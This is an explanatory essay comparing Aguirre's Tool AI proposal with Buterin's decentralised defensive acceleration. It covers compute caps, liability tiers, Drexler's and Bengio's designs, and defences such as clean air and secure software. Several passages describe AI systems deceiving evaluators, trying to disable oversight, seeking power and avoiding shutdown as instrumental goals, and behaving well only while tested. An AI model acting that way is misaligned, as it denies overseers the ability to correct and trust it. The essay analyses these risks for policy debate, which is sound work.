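# Tool AI and Decentralised Defensive Acceleration: Two Proposals for a Safe AI Future Compared

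## What the two proposals are and why they are compared

Tool AI and decentralised defensive acceleration (d/acc) are two proposals for living with very capable artificial intelligence. Supporters of Tool AI want developers to build systems that work under people's direction and extend what they can do, and to limit how independently those systems act, the range of work they do, or both. Supporters of d/acc want society to speed up the development of technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, without concentrating power. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, sets out Tool AI at length. The name d/acc comes from *My techno-optimism* (2023) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum.

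People compare the two proposals because both are alternatives to "the default race toward AGI", as the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025) calls it.

### The race that both proposals reject

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work and can act on its own. Such a system could keep an office's accounts and negotiate with its suppliers without being told what to do next. Definitions vary. According to leaked documents, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by a sum of money, $100 billion. Aguirre instead divides it into autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how many kinds of task it can handle) and intelligence (how well it does them). He reserves the term "full" AGI for systems that perform at top expert level or better on roughly every intellectual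 task, which no single human does.

Superintelligence is a later stage, at which AI would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. A chess program on an ordinary phone already beats any human player, and a superintelligent system would outperform people by a similar margin in medicine, engineering and military strategy as well.

A few large companies are trying to build these systems, and several of them, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, began with AGI as their founding aim. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, much of it through human labour, and a company whose systems could do that labour might capture a good part of the money. Governments talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership, but Aguirre thinks they privately regard AGI as a military revolution on the scale of nuclear weapons and fear that a rival will get it first. These incentives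 create a race. A company or state might well prefer a slower pace, but if it slows down alone, it gives up the lead.

Aguirre and Buterin both think this will end badly, but they focus on different outcomes. Aguirre thinks AI itself will probably end up in control, because systems that think better and act faster than people will absorb power from whoever built them. Buterin also takes the risk of extinction seriously, but he gives considerable attention to the danger of rule by a small human elite. He observed in 2023 that OpenAI could serve over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees. Similar management technology might let a political elite of 500 people control an entire country, with no distant province left where opponents could regroup.

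By December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps without needing approval for each one. An ordinary chatbot asked about a trip to Rome lists flights, while an agent books the seat and moves the dentist's appointment that clashes with the trip. In March 2025, Aguirre could still describe general-purpose AI as mostly tool-like, partly by design but largely because the systems were not yet competent enough for anyone to trust them with complicated actions. That second reason has largely gone, so AI will now stay a tool only if people decide to keep it one.

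Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the few laboratories leading AI development, and some of their own people are uneasy. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing both it and OpenAI, a previous employer, of not acting responsibly. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier. Franzen worries that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others, which is close to one half of Buterin's worry, but does not share the fear of extinction.

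Open-weight models are some months behind the leading models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone with the hardware can run or modify it. The developer of a closed model can refuse access to a user or change what the model offers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once its parameters are published.

How many months open models lag behind depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capability. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten on tests with private data, so the public tests may make open models look somewhat better than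 they are. If lags of this size persist, anyone with enough computing power will be able to do within a year what only a few laboratories can do now. This matters to both camps because rules that bind only the largest laboratories will not work for long, and anyone who wants to build defences against a new capability has less than a year to do it.

### The two proposals

Aguirre defines Tool AI using his three properties, autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers may push one of them a long way, or two with great care, but they should not build a system that is high in all three. An auction-bidding bot acts alone but can only bid. A small language model can discuss anything, though not especially well, and takes no action. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is superb at one game. Aguirre accepts all of these, along with many much stronger systems, including question-answering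 "oracles", specialised scientific models and larger systems in which people can follow what the parts are doing and keep the important decisions. *Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of his essay, warns that being a tool does not make a system safe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. A chainsaw can maim its owner, but unlike the tiger it does not act on its own. Aguirre would enforce his limit by law, with caps on the computing power used to train and run AI and heavier liability for the riskiest systems. He allows that humanity may one day choose to go further, once it knows how to do so safely.

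Understanding d/acc requires the idea of an offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to protect against the attack. Email spam favours the attacker, because sending a million messages costs the sender almost nothing, while every recipient needs a filter. Buterin points out that the need to fight spam left email in the hands of a few big providers and made it very hard to run one's own mail server. Easy attacks thus pushed people to depend on large protectors. He sees the reverse in Switzerland, where mountains make invasion difficult and the cantons hold power.

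Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, asks people to build technologies that shift the balance towards defence without relying on central authorities to keep everyone safe. The "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive. "Differential" refers to the older idea of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Buterin's examples include air filters that slow any airborne disease, vaccines with published designs, hardened operating systems, and Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that attaches corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them. He supports acceleration because he thinks technology has done enormous good, and that a country or company that stops developing it will lose out to those that continue.

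### Two different questions

Tool AI is a proposal about what kind of AI developers should build, while d/acc is a proposal about which technologies society should speed up and who should control them. Those technologies don't have to involve AI; an air filter, for example, counts as d/acc. Buterin says the philosophy would hold up even if most fears about AI proved unfounded.

Some systems would satisfy supporters of one proposal and worry supporters of the other. A face-recognition system in an interior ministry qualifies as a tool if it does only that task and an officer approves every match, but it gives the state the kind of reach that Buterin wants to prevent. An agent that finds and repairs security flaws in a hospital's servers without waiting for human approval is decentralised defence if the hospital owns it and can inspect it. A Tool AI advocate would still want to know what else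 the agent can do and what stops it from doing so. AI World describes a study by the Centre for Future Generations that makes a similar distinction, with one variable for whether AI advances rapidly towards autonomous, general systems and another for whether few or many actors hold the power to develop it.

The proposals overlap, and Buterin and Aguirre do not treat them as strict opposites. Buterin's path to superintelligence begins with "AI-as-tools" rather than highly autonomous agents, and he wants developers to make "mecha suits for the human mind" (mecha are the giant robots that human pilots wear or drive in Japanese comics). Aguirre proposes a national effort to rewrite existing software in a form that engineers can prove secure, which would also fit d/acc. Both men contributed to AI Pathways, the 2025 project in which the Foresight Institute describes one future for each proposal.

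### One protein model under both proposals

Suppose a laboratory announces a new model that designs proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells and make up many drugs and vaccines. A biologist describes a target, such as a patch on the surface of a virus, and the model returns designs for proteins that should stick to it.

A Tool AI advocate first considers how autonomous and how general a system is. On its own, the protein model is reassuring on both counts. It may be better than any human at its one task, but it does only that task, and only when a biologist runs it. Aguirre classes AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as narrow AI for similar reasons. If the company connected the model to a general-purpose agent that reads the scientific literature, picks the target, orders the material from a laboratory, studies the results and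 starts another round, the whole system would be much closer to the combination that Aguirre wants to forbid, even though the protein model itself had not changed.

At that point the advocate would insist that a person make the important decisions, above all what to synthesise. For anything the system still does alone, Aguirre wants the kind of guarantee engineers give in other safety-critical fields, which states the probability of failure and justifies the figure. He also wants developers of systems that score high on all three properties to face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if no one could show they were careless. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection, which would give the company a financial reason to sell the narrower product.

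A d/acc advocate starts by asking whether the world is safer with the model in it, which none of this settles. Here, that means asking whether the model helps vaccine makers more than it helps attackers. Buterin wrote in 2023 that a person could already design a genetic sequence, send it off for synthesis and receive it within five days, and that engineered plagues are especially worrying because nobody may be able to tell who released them. The defences he proposes, which do not yet exist in full, would detect an outbreak automatically and let local facilities make vaccines from open designs, all within a month, while cleaner indoor air slows the spread. A protein-design model mostly makes the vaccine arrive sooner where these defences are in place, but could favour the attacker where they are missing. The d/acc response to a worrying model may therefore be to spend money on something other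 than the model, such as air sensors or local vaccine production.

The d/acc advocate also asks who can use the model. If only the company's approved customers can, a vaccine maker elsewhere needs the company's permission in an emergency. Buterin tends to favour openness, and regards closed-source habits in biotechnology as a mild but harmful form of central control. Aguirre would restrict the release of powerful models, much as governments restrict technical details about nuclear weapons and explosives, because anyone can strip out a model's safety measures once its weights are published. But d/acc does not oblige anyone to publish everything. If the model helped attackers more than defenders, publishing it would further decentralisation but weaken defence, and Buterin criticises enthusiasts for decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence.

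Aguirre and Buterin differ less on the principle of liability than on who should bear most of it. Aguirre focuses on the developer. Buterin would start with the user, who decides what the AI does, and then include developers and firms that offer the model as a service, because individual users may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. More unusually, he also suggests holding liable the owner of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to do serious harm. In the protein case, that might be a laboratory with badly secured machines.

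### Where the two part

The protein model stayed a tool only as long as nobody connected it to an agent, and the agent is probably worth more to the company than the tool. The main doubt about Tool AI is whether law or engineering can keep AI a tool under that kind of commercial pressure. The matching doubt about d/acc is whether defence can keep up with attack when AI speeds up both.

Caps on computing need an enforcer, who will hold a great deal of power, while wide access to strong models means trusting a great many strangers. Both proposals also have to account for the harm done by delaying technology. Aguirre admits that cures for disease will take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost"; Buterin considers even a ten-year delay to technology extremely harmful, though he makes a partial exception for the most advanced AI. Timing matters too, since limits on AI work only if they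 come before the systems they forbid, and putting air filters, secure software and local vaccine plants in place around the world may take decades.

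## The case for keeping AI as a tool

Holden Karnofsky distinguished between AI tools and AI agents in 2012, when he helped run GiveWell, a group that recommends charities to donors. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it. One of his reasons was that the institute assumed a very intelligent AI would act on the world in pursuit of a goal, whereas he thought developers could build one that didn't.

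### Finding a plan and carrying it out

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each one by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The driver can follow it, change the settings and look again, or ignore it. In his terms, both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then shows a person that action, its likely consequences and the other options that scored well, while an agent carries the action out. Since the calculation is the same in both cases, a programmer who can write it as a separate step can also choose whether the software displays the result or acts on it.

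The forum post *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans that would work: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, whereas a tool would print both plans and let its readers choose.

Karnofsky also thought a tool would be safer because it would have no incentive to mislead people. Google Maps, for example, has no goal that depends on the driver taking its route. It can misinterpret a request and rank the wrong route first, but people can find that kind of error by testing. The Singularity Institute hoped to work out goals that would be safe to give to an all-powerful agent. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster under that plan above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the safety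 argument. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this one allowed no trial run. With a tool, people could test a set of goals before giving them to any agent.

He also considered whether a tool could stay passive in practice. Gathering data is a kind of action, so he suggested that a tool should work from the data it has and recommend what else to collect. People could let it collect some kinds of data unchecked once experience showed that their checks were unnecessary. He also thought that self-improvement did not require an agent, since a tool could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop. Critics replied that such a tool would be hard to build. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* summarises another of their arguments, that it would be less commercially valuable than an agent.

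Karnofsky was describing software in which a programmer had written the scoring step, and he was not highly confident that intelligence always divides so neatly. Today's leading systems are neural networks. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, and nobody writes a scoring step that an engineer could inspect. Part of his distinction still holds, because the network produces only text or other data, and ordinary software around it carries out actions such as booking or buying. His assurance that a tool has no reason to mislead is harder to defend. Aguirre points to tests in which even fairly passive systems deceived evaluators about their goals or tried to disable oversight. Leaving out the command that executes a plan is therefore not enough, and supporters of Tool AI have to explain which trained systems are safe to build.

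### Why the combination is dangerous

Aguirre's answer depends on autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the reasoning is easiest to see by removing one at a time.

A top chess program will play chess and do nothing else, even though nobody can predict its moves. Aguirre treats this predictable scope as the mark of a narrow system, and general systems lack it. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 learned to predict text, and in doing so acquired abilities that its trainers had neither intended nor foreseen. If a general system is passive, a person still decides what to do with its answers. If it is general and autonomous but weak, like a limited personal assistant, people can usually notice and correct its mistakes. A system that is general, autonomous and highly capable offers none of these protections. Its developers don't know everything it can do, nobody approves its actions, and it may be too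 clever for anyone to catch its mistakes reliably.

Giving a highly capable agent a goal adds to the risk, even if the goal doesn't mention power. Whether a company tells the agent to make money or a government tells it to reduce pollution, the agent has reason to seek money and influence, which help with almost any task, and to avoid being switched off before it finishes. Researchers call these intermediate aims instrumental goals. Aguirre compares them with the behaviour of companies, which set out to make a profit and end up lobbying against regulation or hiding evidence that their products do harm. A narrow or passive system has little scope to pursue such aims.

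The three properties are hard to separate, though. Aguirre concedes that pushing any one of them very far tends to raise the others, and his own arithmetic shows how this can happen. If a task has 20 steps and a system gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, it completes the task only about half the time, so a person has to watch it. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 98 per cent of the time. The developers may only have wanted a more accurate system, but their customers can now leave it to work alone. Aguirre suggests deliberately training some systems to plan poorly, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do.

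### Why alignment would not be enough

Many AI researchers would rather make AGI safe than refuse to build it. They work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. Aguirre thinks that nobody knows how to solve this problem for very advanced systems, and that solving it would still leave much of the danger.

He divides the problem into working out what people want, getting a system to behave accordingly, and making it care about those wishes, so that it would behave the same way even if it could get away with something else. Training rewards behaviour, so it can help with the first two, but caring is different because a system can behave well without it. Some psychopaths know what other people consider right and can act accordingly for years when it suits them. If an AI system understands that developers are testing and retraining it, its good behaviour in the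 tests is weak evidence of how it will behave later.

Even if researchers solved the problem, they would still have to decide whose wishes the system should follow. If it obeys its owner, it gives the owner enormous power and gives every rival government a reason to sabotage the project or attack before it is finished. If it follows its own judgement of what is good for humanity, it might govern well, but people would no longer be in charge. Aguirre thinks rival powers would feel threatened in either case, because an AGI endangers its owner's enemies if it is controlled and everyone if it is not.

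People might also give up control without any rebellion by the machines. A chief executive whose competitors use AGI has to use it too, or lose business. The system's advice keeps proving good, until the executive is approving plans that nobody in the company fully understands. Aguirre imagines the human role shrinking to a click on "yes, go ahead". He also asks readers to picture running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. In one working day, the staff would do about five months of work.

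For superintelligence, he uses a harsher comparison, a fern trying to control General Motors. Even if the company's rules required everyone to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not understand or direct their work. He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. Roughly, a controller needs as many possible responses as the thing it controls has ways of varying.

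The law is less conclusive than Aguirre suggests. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every molecule of air, because it controls only the temperature. Similarly, people might not need to follow everything a superintelligence did if they could rely on a few safeguards, such as an off switch that always worked. Aguirre himself hopes that engineers using quite different methods might one day prove mathematically that such safeguards work. His case is better read as a claim that nobody can guarantee this now. That is weaker than saying control is impossible, but it is enough to support his policy, under which developers would wait until someone can.

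### Caps, liability and tiers

Aguirre proposes four measures. The first is an accounting system for computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Companies would have to report any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. In early 2025, running a model that fast took roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies would begin with quarterly estimates and eventually attach cryptographic proof to every output.

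If a company uses a large model to produce training material for a small one, the computing that went into the large model also counts towards the small model's total. Otherwise a developer could pass a very powerful system through several stages and report only the computing used in the last. Regulators need these figures to enforce a cap, and developers need them to show that a smaller system deserves lighter treatment.

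The second measure is a pair of hard caps, which Aguirre would start at 10²⁷ FLOP for all the computing behind any output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. The first cap is about 50 times his estimate for GPT-4 and was higher than any model had reached when he wrote. The second would hold a system as inefficient as o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to roughly human speed. He estimates that o3 probably used between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP per puzzle on one test. Competent people solve each of those puzzles in ten to a hundred seconds, so o3 would need about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to match them.

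The main weakness of the caps is that more efficient systems could run faster under them. In image recognition, the computing needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same happened with the most capable systems, after five years a developer could do under the cap what would once have taken nearly 100 times as much computing. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit, and the few companies that make advanced chips would help enforce it. He intends the caps mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and accepts that a dangerous AGI might fit beneath them.

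Liability is meant to deal with those systems. Every company responsible for a system high in all three properties would be strictly liable for it, not just the developer. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence and face criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order a dangerous project to stop. A developer could avoid these rules by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that it uses no more than a tenth of the computing the caps allow. To count as passive, a system must remain so "even under modest modification", which excludes a chatbot that a programmer could quickly turn into an agent.

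Aguirre wants liability partly because it could be introduced quickly. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. But developers are already liable for harm they cause, so legislators would only have to specify the extra liability for the riskiest systems. In the longer run, he thinks AI needs safety regulation like that for aircraft and medicines. His fourth measure is a set of tiers whose requirements grow as a system combines more of the three properties. The higher tiers require a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

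| Tier | Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on risk and use; may need an approved safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on major harm, with a kill switch that nobody can remove |
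| 4 | Above either compute cap | Ban until countries agree to lift the cap | Ban until countries agree to lift the cap |

Aguirre classes GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert-level, which puts it in tier 1. AlphaFold is also in tier 1, because it is expert but narrow. A self-driving car is autonomous and narrow. MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and a range of video games, is in tier 2 because it counts as both general and intelligent. It seems odd to supervise a game-playing program more strictly than GPT-4, and the example shows how rough the three tests are. Aguirre would make exceptions for especially risky uses. An expert virology system, for instance, should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

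The AI agents on sale in late 2026 are harder to classify. Aguirre already counted o3, a general model like GPT-4, as strong in intelligence. His test for autonomy covers any system that can carry out long, consequential tasks without much oversight, or could easily be adapted to do so. Agents that finish a day's programming alone meet that test, and the best of them arguably belong in tier 3. A government that adopted his scheme today would therefore have to restrict products that customers already rely on.

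### From the essay to *A Better Path for AI*

Aguirre is chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. His essay series *A Better Path for AI* appeared in May 2026 and builds on the institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The declaration calls for "meaningful human control", meaning that people should have both the authority and the capacity to understand, guide, forbid and override what AI systems do. A chief executive who can legally stop the company's AI but no longer understands its plans would not meet this standard, because they lack the capacity.

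Donline (2026), the blog of one of the declaration's signatories, reprints the series' launch announcement. Most of the framework develops the 2025 essay. It keeps the essay's limits on computing power, meant to block superintelligence, and its tiered oversight, which becomes stricter as capability and risk increase. It also ties responsibility to autonomy, so that companies have a commercial reason to sell controllable tools instead of autonomous agents.

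The series also covers races for attention, attachment and automation, and not only the race for superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a podcast episode with Aguirre. This wider scope matters because a companion chatbot, for example, may know less than an expert and take no action in the world, so it would face few requirements under the 2025 tiers. But if its maker designs it to keep a lonely user talking, it is a poor example of a tool that serves its user.

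Aguirre's alternative is a tool built for a particular job. The episode pairs this with liability, limits on access and guardrails outside the model. External guardrails are a response to Aguirre's earlier point that people can remove a model's own safety measures. For example, separate software can block an agent's payments above a certain sum however the model behaves, but only while the agent has to make its payments through that software.

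### Two designs for general AI without a general agent

Laws can forbid a dangerous combination, but engineers still need a way to build something useful in its place. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described one in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could become extremely capable in every field without anyone building a single agent that could do it all. Companies would instead develop many services, each with a limited task, time and resources. Together, the services could do almost anything, because some would develop new services when people needed them.

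A health ministry planning a vaccine factory might use one AI service to draft designs, another to check them against safety rules and another to estimate costs. Officials would compare the results and choose. None of the services would need the goal of getting the factory built, and each would stop after finishing its task. Drexler applied the same idea to AI research, which consists of tasks such as proposing designs, running experiments and checking results. Automating those tasks could make AI improve very quickly without any system rewriting itself to pursue its own goals.

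Aguirre cites Drexler's model as a developed form of his own idea that people can combine limited components into a powerful system they still control. He wants the parts to communicate in ways people can follow, even if other ways would be more efficient. He also thinks compute caps would help, because a modular system takes more engineering effort and might otherwise lose out to one enormous network. Coordinating the parts is difficult. The work is slow if officials pass every result from one service to the next, but if software does this, sets the subtasks and decides when to try again, it begins to look like the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

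Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has proposed a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. He and his colleagues describe this system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part, the world model, produces theories that could explain the available observations. The other part uses those theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer.

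Bengio worries that today's language models learn to imitate people and then to please them. People pursue goals and sometimes deceive one another, so a model that imitates them well may learn to do both. Scientist AI would treat a sentence on the internet as evidence that somebody wrote it, and then look for the best explanation of why they did. The sentence might be true, or its author might be mistaken or selling something. If asked whether a drug damages the liver, the system would weigh all the theories that fit the evidence. If two plausible theories disagreed, it would give an uncertain answer, whereas a system trained to please might choose one theory and sound sure of it.

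Such a system could help researchers choose experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for someone else's agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and blocking the action if that probability was too high. This would be useful even if efforts to prevent the development of agents failed. But a machine that predicts the effects of actions can also help to plan them. Although the system would have no goals of its own, a user could supply one by asking which of a thousand possible actions was most likely to crash a bank's computers, and then carry out that action.

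Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan supported by theoretical arguments. The design would have to work at the scale of the leading models to show that developers can have general intelligence without the goals Aguirre fears.

### Three versions of Tool AI

The strictest version of Tool AI would allow only narrow systems. Regulators could check fairly easily whether a system stayed within its field, and some very valuable systems would qualify, such as AlphaFold, which needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. But this version would rule out general language models, which neither Karnofsky nor Aguirre proposes. It would also leave some serious dangers in place, because a narrow system can be expert in something harmful, as the virology system shows.

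Another version allows general systems as long as they do not act. Karnofsky's idea of an AGI that works like Google Maps is one example, and Bengio's Scientist AI is another. People would get expert answers on any subject and make the decisions themselves. This fails if someone connects the system to software that carries out its answers, which is especially hard to prevent with an open-weight model.

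The most permissive version accepts autonomy under tight supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice that developers can make separately from capability. It proposes that an independent body issue certificates describing how an agent behaves, and that evaluators measure autonomy directly, since most current tests measure only capability. This is in tension with Aguirre's warning that autonomy and capability tend to rise together. Developers can limit what an agent may do alone, but if those limits fail, a more capable model can do more damage.

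Aguirre wants a guarantee for unsupervised actions, and the most reliable kind would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. When he wrote, engineers could prove simple properties of quite short programs. He hoped that AI-powered proof software would make such proofs possible for the larger programs that surround a model, and perhaps for the model itself.

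These positions differ in how they would let a hospital use AI to repair security flaws in its servers. A supporter of narrow systems would approve a program that could only do that job. Someone who accepts general systems without autonomy would let a powerful model find the flaws and write the repairs, but an engineer would have to install them, and an attacker who struck at night might have several hours before the engineer arrived. Under supervised autonomy, the agent could install the repairs at once if the hospital had good reason to believe it could not access patients' records or life-support machines.

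## The case for decentralised defensive acceleration

Supporters of Tool AI disagree about how much freedom to give an agent that repairs a hospital's servers. Buterin would start by running the servers on software that nobody could easily break into, so that the hospital would depend less on having a better AI than its attackers have.

Buterin set out this approach in *My techno-optimism*, a month after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for markets to build it. Buterin shares much of that enthusiasm but thinks the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that profit-seeking companies will not find the best direction on their own.

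### Steering technology

Over the past century, life expectancy rose so much that the world wars and the Spanish flu are only dips on the chart. Buterin is therefore uneasy about slowing technology down. He thinks people can steer it instead, and he gives two environmental examples. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed, in the Montreal Protocol, to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of concern about the climate persuaded governments and companies to fund research. In both cases newer technology helped repair damage done by older technology, but only because people set out to repair it.

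Those repairs came after the damage, which was slow enough to reverse. An engineered plague might not leave time for that, and Buterin thinks a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. Protections against such threats have to exist beforehand, when few customers want to pay for them. Nobody can bill people who stayed well because the air was clean, whereas a drug company can sell treatments to the sick. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) credits Buterin with combining aims that people often think conflict, such as going faster and maximising safety, but Buterin said little that year about how to make the safer technologies profitable.

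### Mountains, islands and steppe

Buterin argues more broadly that places that are easy to defend tend to have freer governments. Besides Switzerland, he points to Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia where, according to the political scientist James C. Scott, people long lived beyond the reach of the valley kingdoms. He contrasts both with the Eurasian steppe, open grassland that mounted armies could cross quickly. Islands have a similar advantage to mountains because the sea hinders armies more than merchants, so islanders can trade with strangers with less fear of them.

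On the steppe, a community without a strong army could lose everything to a neighbour, so people needed a ruler who could raise an army. The ruler could then demand taxes and obedience, because living without his protection was more dangerous than putting up with him. A few hundred people in the mountains could defend a pass themselves, so they had less need of such a ruler.

Buterin offers examples of this pattern rather than a survey of countries, and there are exceptions. The sea protected Japan too, but for more than two centuries its shoguns kept strict control and allowed very little foreign trade. Easy defence can shield a harsh government as well as a free one. The Dutch Republic was flat and easy to invade, yet it had no king, and in 1672 the Dutch flooded their own fields to stop a French army. This exception supports Buterin's case, because the Dutch created a barrier where the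 land had none, and he hopes technology can do the same for everyone.

It also matters who controls the barrier. In his January 2025 review, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin contrasts Switzerland and Zomia with medieval lords and castles. A castle is hard to capture, but the villagers who shelter in it depend on the lord who owns the gate.

### What Buterin adds to an older idea

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people should try to delay technologies that threaten humanity's survival and speed up those that reduce such threats. He called this differential technological development. It can work by changing the order in which technologies arrive, without stopping any of them for ever. For example, the world faces ten dangerous years if cheap machines for making DNA arrive ten years before fast vaccines, but it may avoid most of that danger if the vaccines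 come first.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022) as a principle for governments and research funders. One technology can reduce the risk from another by making it safer, protecting people from its effects, or replacing it. For research on a deadly virus, that might mean a better-sealed laboratory, a vaccine, or a harmless relative of the virus that scientists can study instead.

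Buterin calls d/acc a rebranding of this idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. His main addition is that the defences should not need a central authority. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom himself imagined a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, and machines interpret the recordings in real time. Such a system could count as defence, because it might stop a terrorist from making a plague. Buterin cites it as an example of the extreme control that some people think future technologies will require.

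He objects that the authority can itself cause the disaster. Governments paid for experiments that made viruses more dangerous, and he thinks this research may have started the Covid pandemic, whose origin is still disputed. He also blames the World Health Organization for refusing for years to accept that the virus spread through the air. If every country relies on one adviser, they can all make the same mistake.

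Buterin wants decentralised defence in a world that keeps developing. He expects any agreement to stop development to break down eventually, because whoever breaks it gains an advantage. He accepts that limits on the spread of nuclear weapons have worked so far. But a ban works only if nearly every country joins it, while a foundation can fund a better vaccine without anyone else's agreement.

### Surviving when supplies stop

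Buterin divides defence into four fields, two physical and two digital. Large-scale physical defence includes systems that shoot down missiles, but he considers ordinary infrastructure more neglected. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than from the blasts and initial radiation. A town that could produce some of its own food, power and medicine would lose fewer people.

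Solar panels and batteries are a simple example. The panels charge the battery by day, and the battery runs a clinic's refrigerator at night, even if an attacker has shut down the national grid. Rooftop panels are hard to use as weapons, so this technology is easy to classify as defensive.

Starlink, the satellite internet service, is a less clear example of decentralised defence. It helped keep Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion because its dishes communicate directly with satellites and do not need local masts or vulnerable cables. But it also made Ukraine more dependent on the American company that runs the satellites, which can refuse service.

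### Clean air and fast vaccines

Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042. Scientists have just sequenced the virus, and a software update lets pocket air testers detect it. Open instructions for making a vaccine at any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. Most people carry on as usual, because filters and ventilation already remove much of the virus from indoor air. Later, about 60 per cent of people put on masks when their testers sound an alarm and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak is over within two months.

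How an outbreak develops depends on how many people each patient infects. If each infects three, one case leads to about 59,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection. If clean air prevents half of all infections, the number each patient infects falls to 1.5, and the outbreak still grows. If masks and isolation then prevent 40 per cent of the rest, it falls to 0.9, and 1,000 cases lead to only about 350 new ones in the tenth round. Together, these measures can shrink an outbreak without any of them working perfectly or the government forcing everyone to comply.

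Filters trap particles as air passes through them. Far-ultraviolet lamps, which Buterin also supports, use a wavelength that barely penetrates human skin to damage the genetic material of airborne viruses. Messenger RNA vaccines give cells instructions for making a piece of the virus, so a manufacturer can respond to a new virus by changing the instructions and keeping much of the production process. Buterin would like vaccines to come as a nasal spray or inhaled mist, which people could take without needles and, if necessary, without going to a clinic.

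The slow part of making a vaccine available may be showing that it works. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Buterin's goal of having vaccines available around the world within a month would therefore require much faster trials as well as open designs and local factories. Clean air is useful in the meantime because it works against a virus that nobody has identified.

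### Software that resists attack

Buterin finds some encouragement in cryptocurrency's security record. Users' digital wallets hold hundreds of billions of dollars, and anyone who breaks into them can steal anonymously. Thieves take more than he would like, but most of the money has remained safe for over a decade.

He wants to spread methods such as formal verification. Ordinary testing runs a program on many inputs and checks the results, whereas formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every possible input. An engineer writes down a rule, for instance that a wallet never sends money without its owner's signature, and a proof checker checks each step of a proof that the code always obeys it. If the rule is right and the hardware works as expected, no attacker can find an input that makes the code break the rule. But the proof covers only what the engineer thought to write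 down, and it would not stop a thief from tricking the owner into signing.

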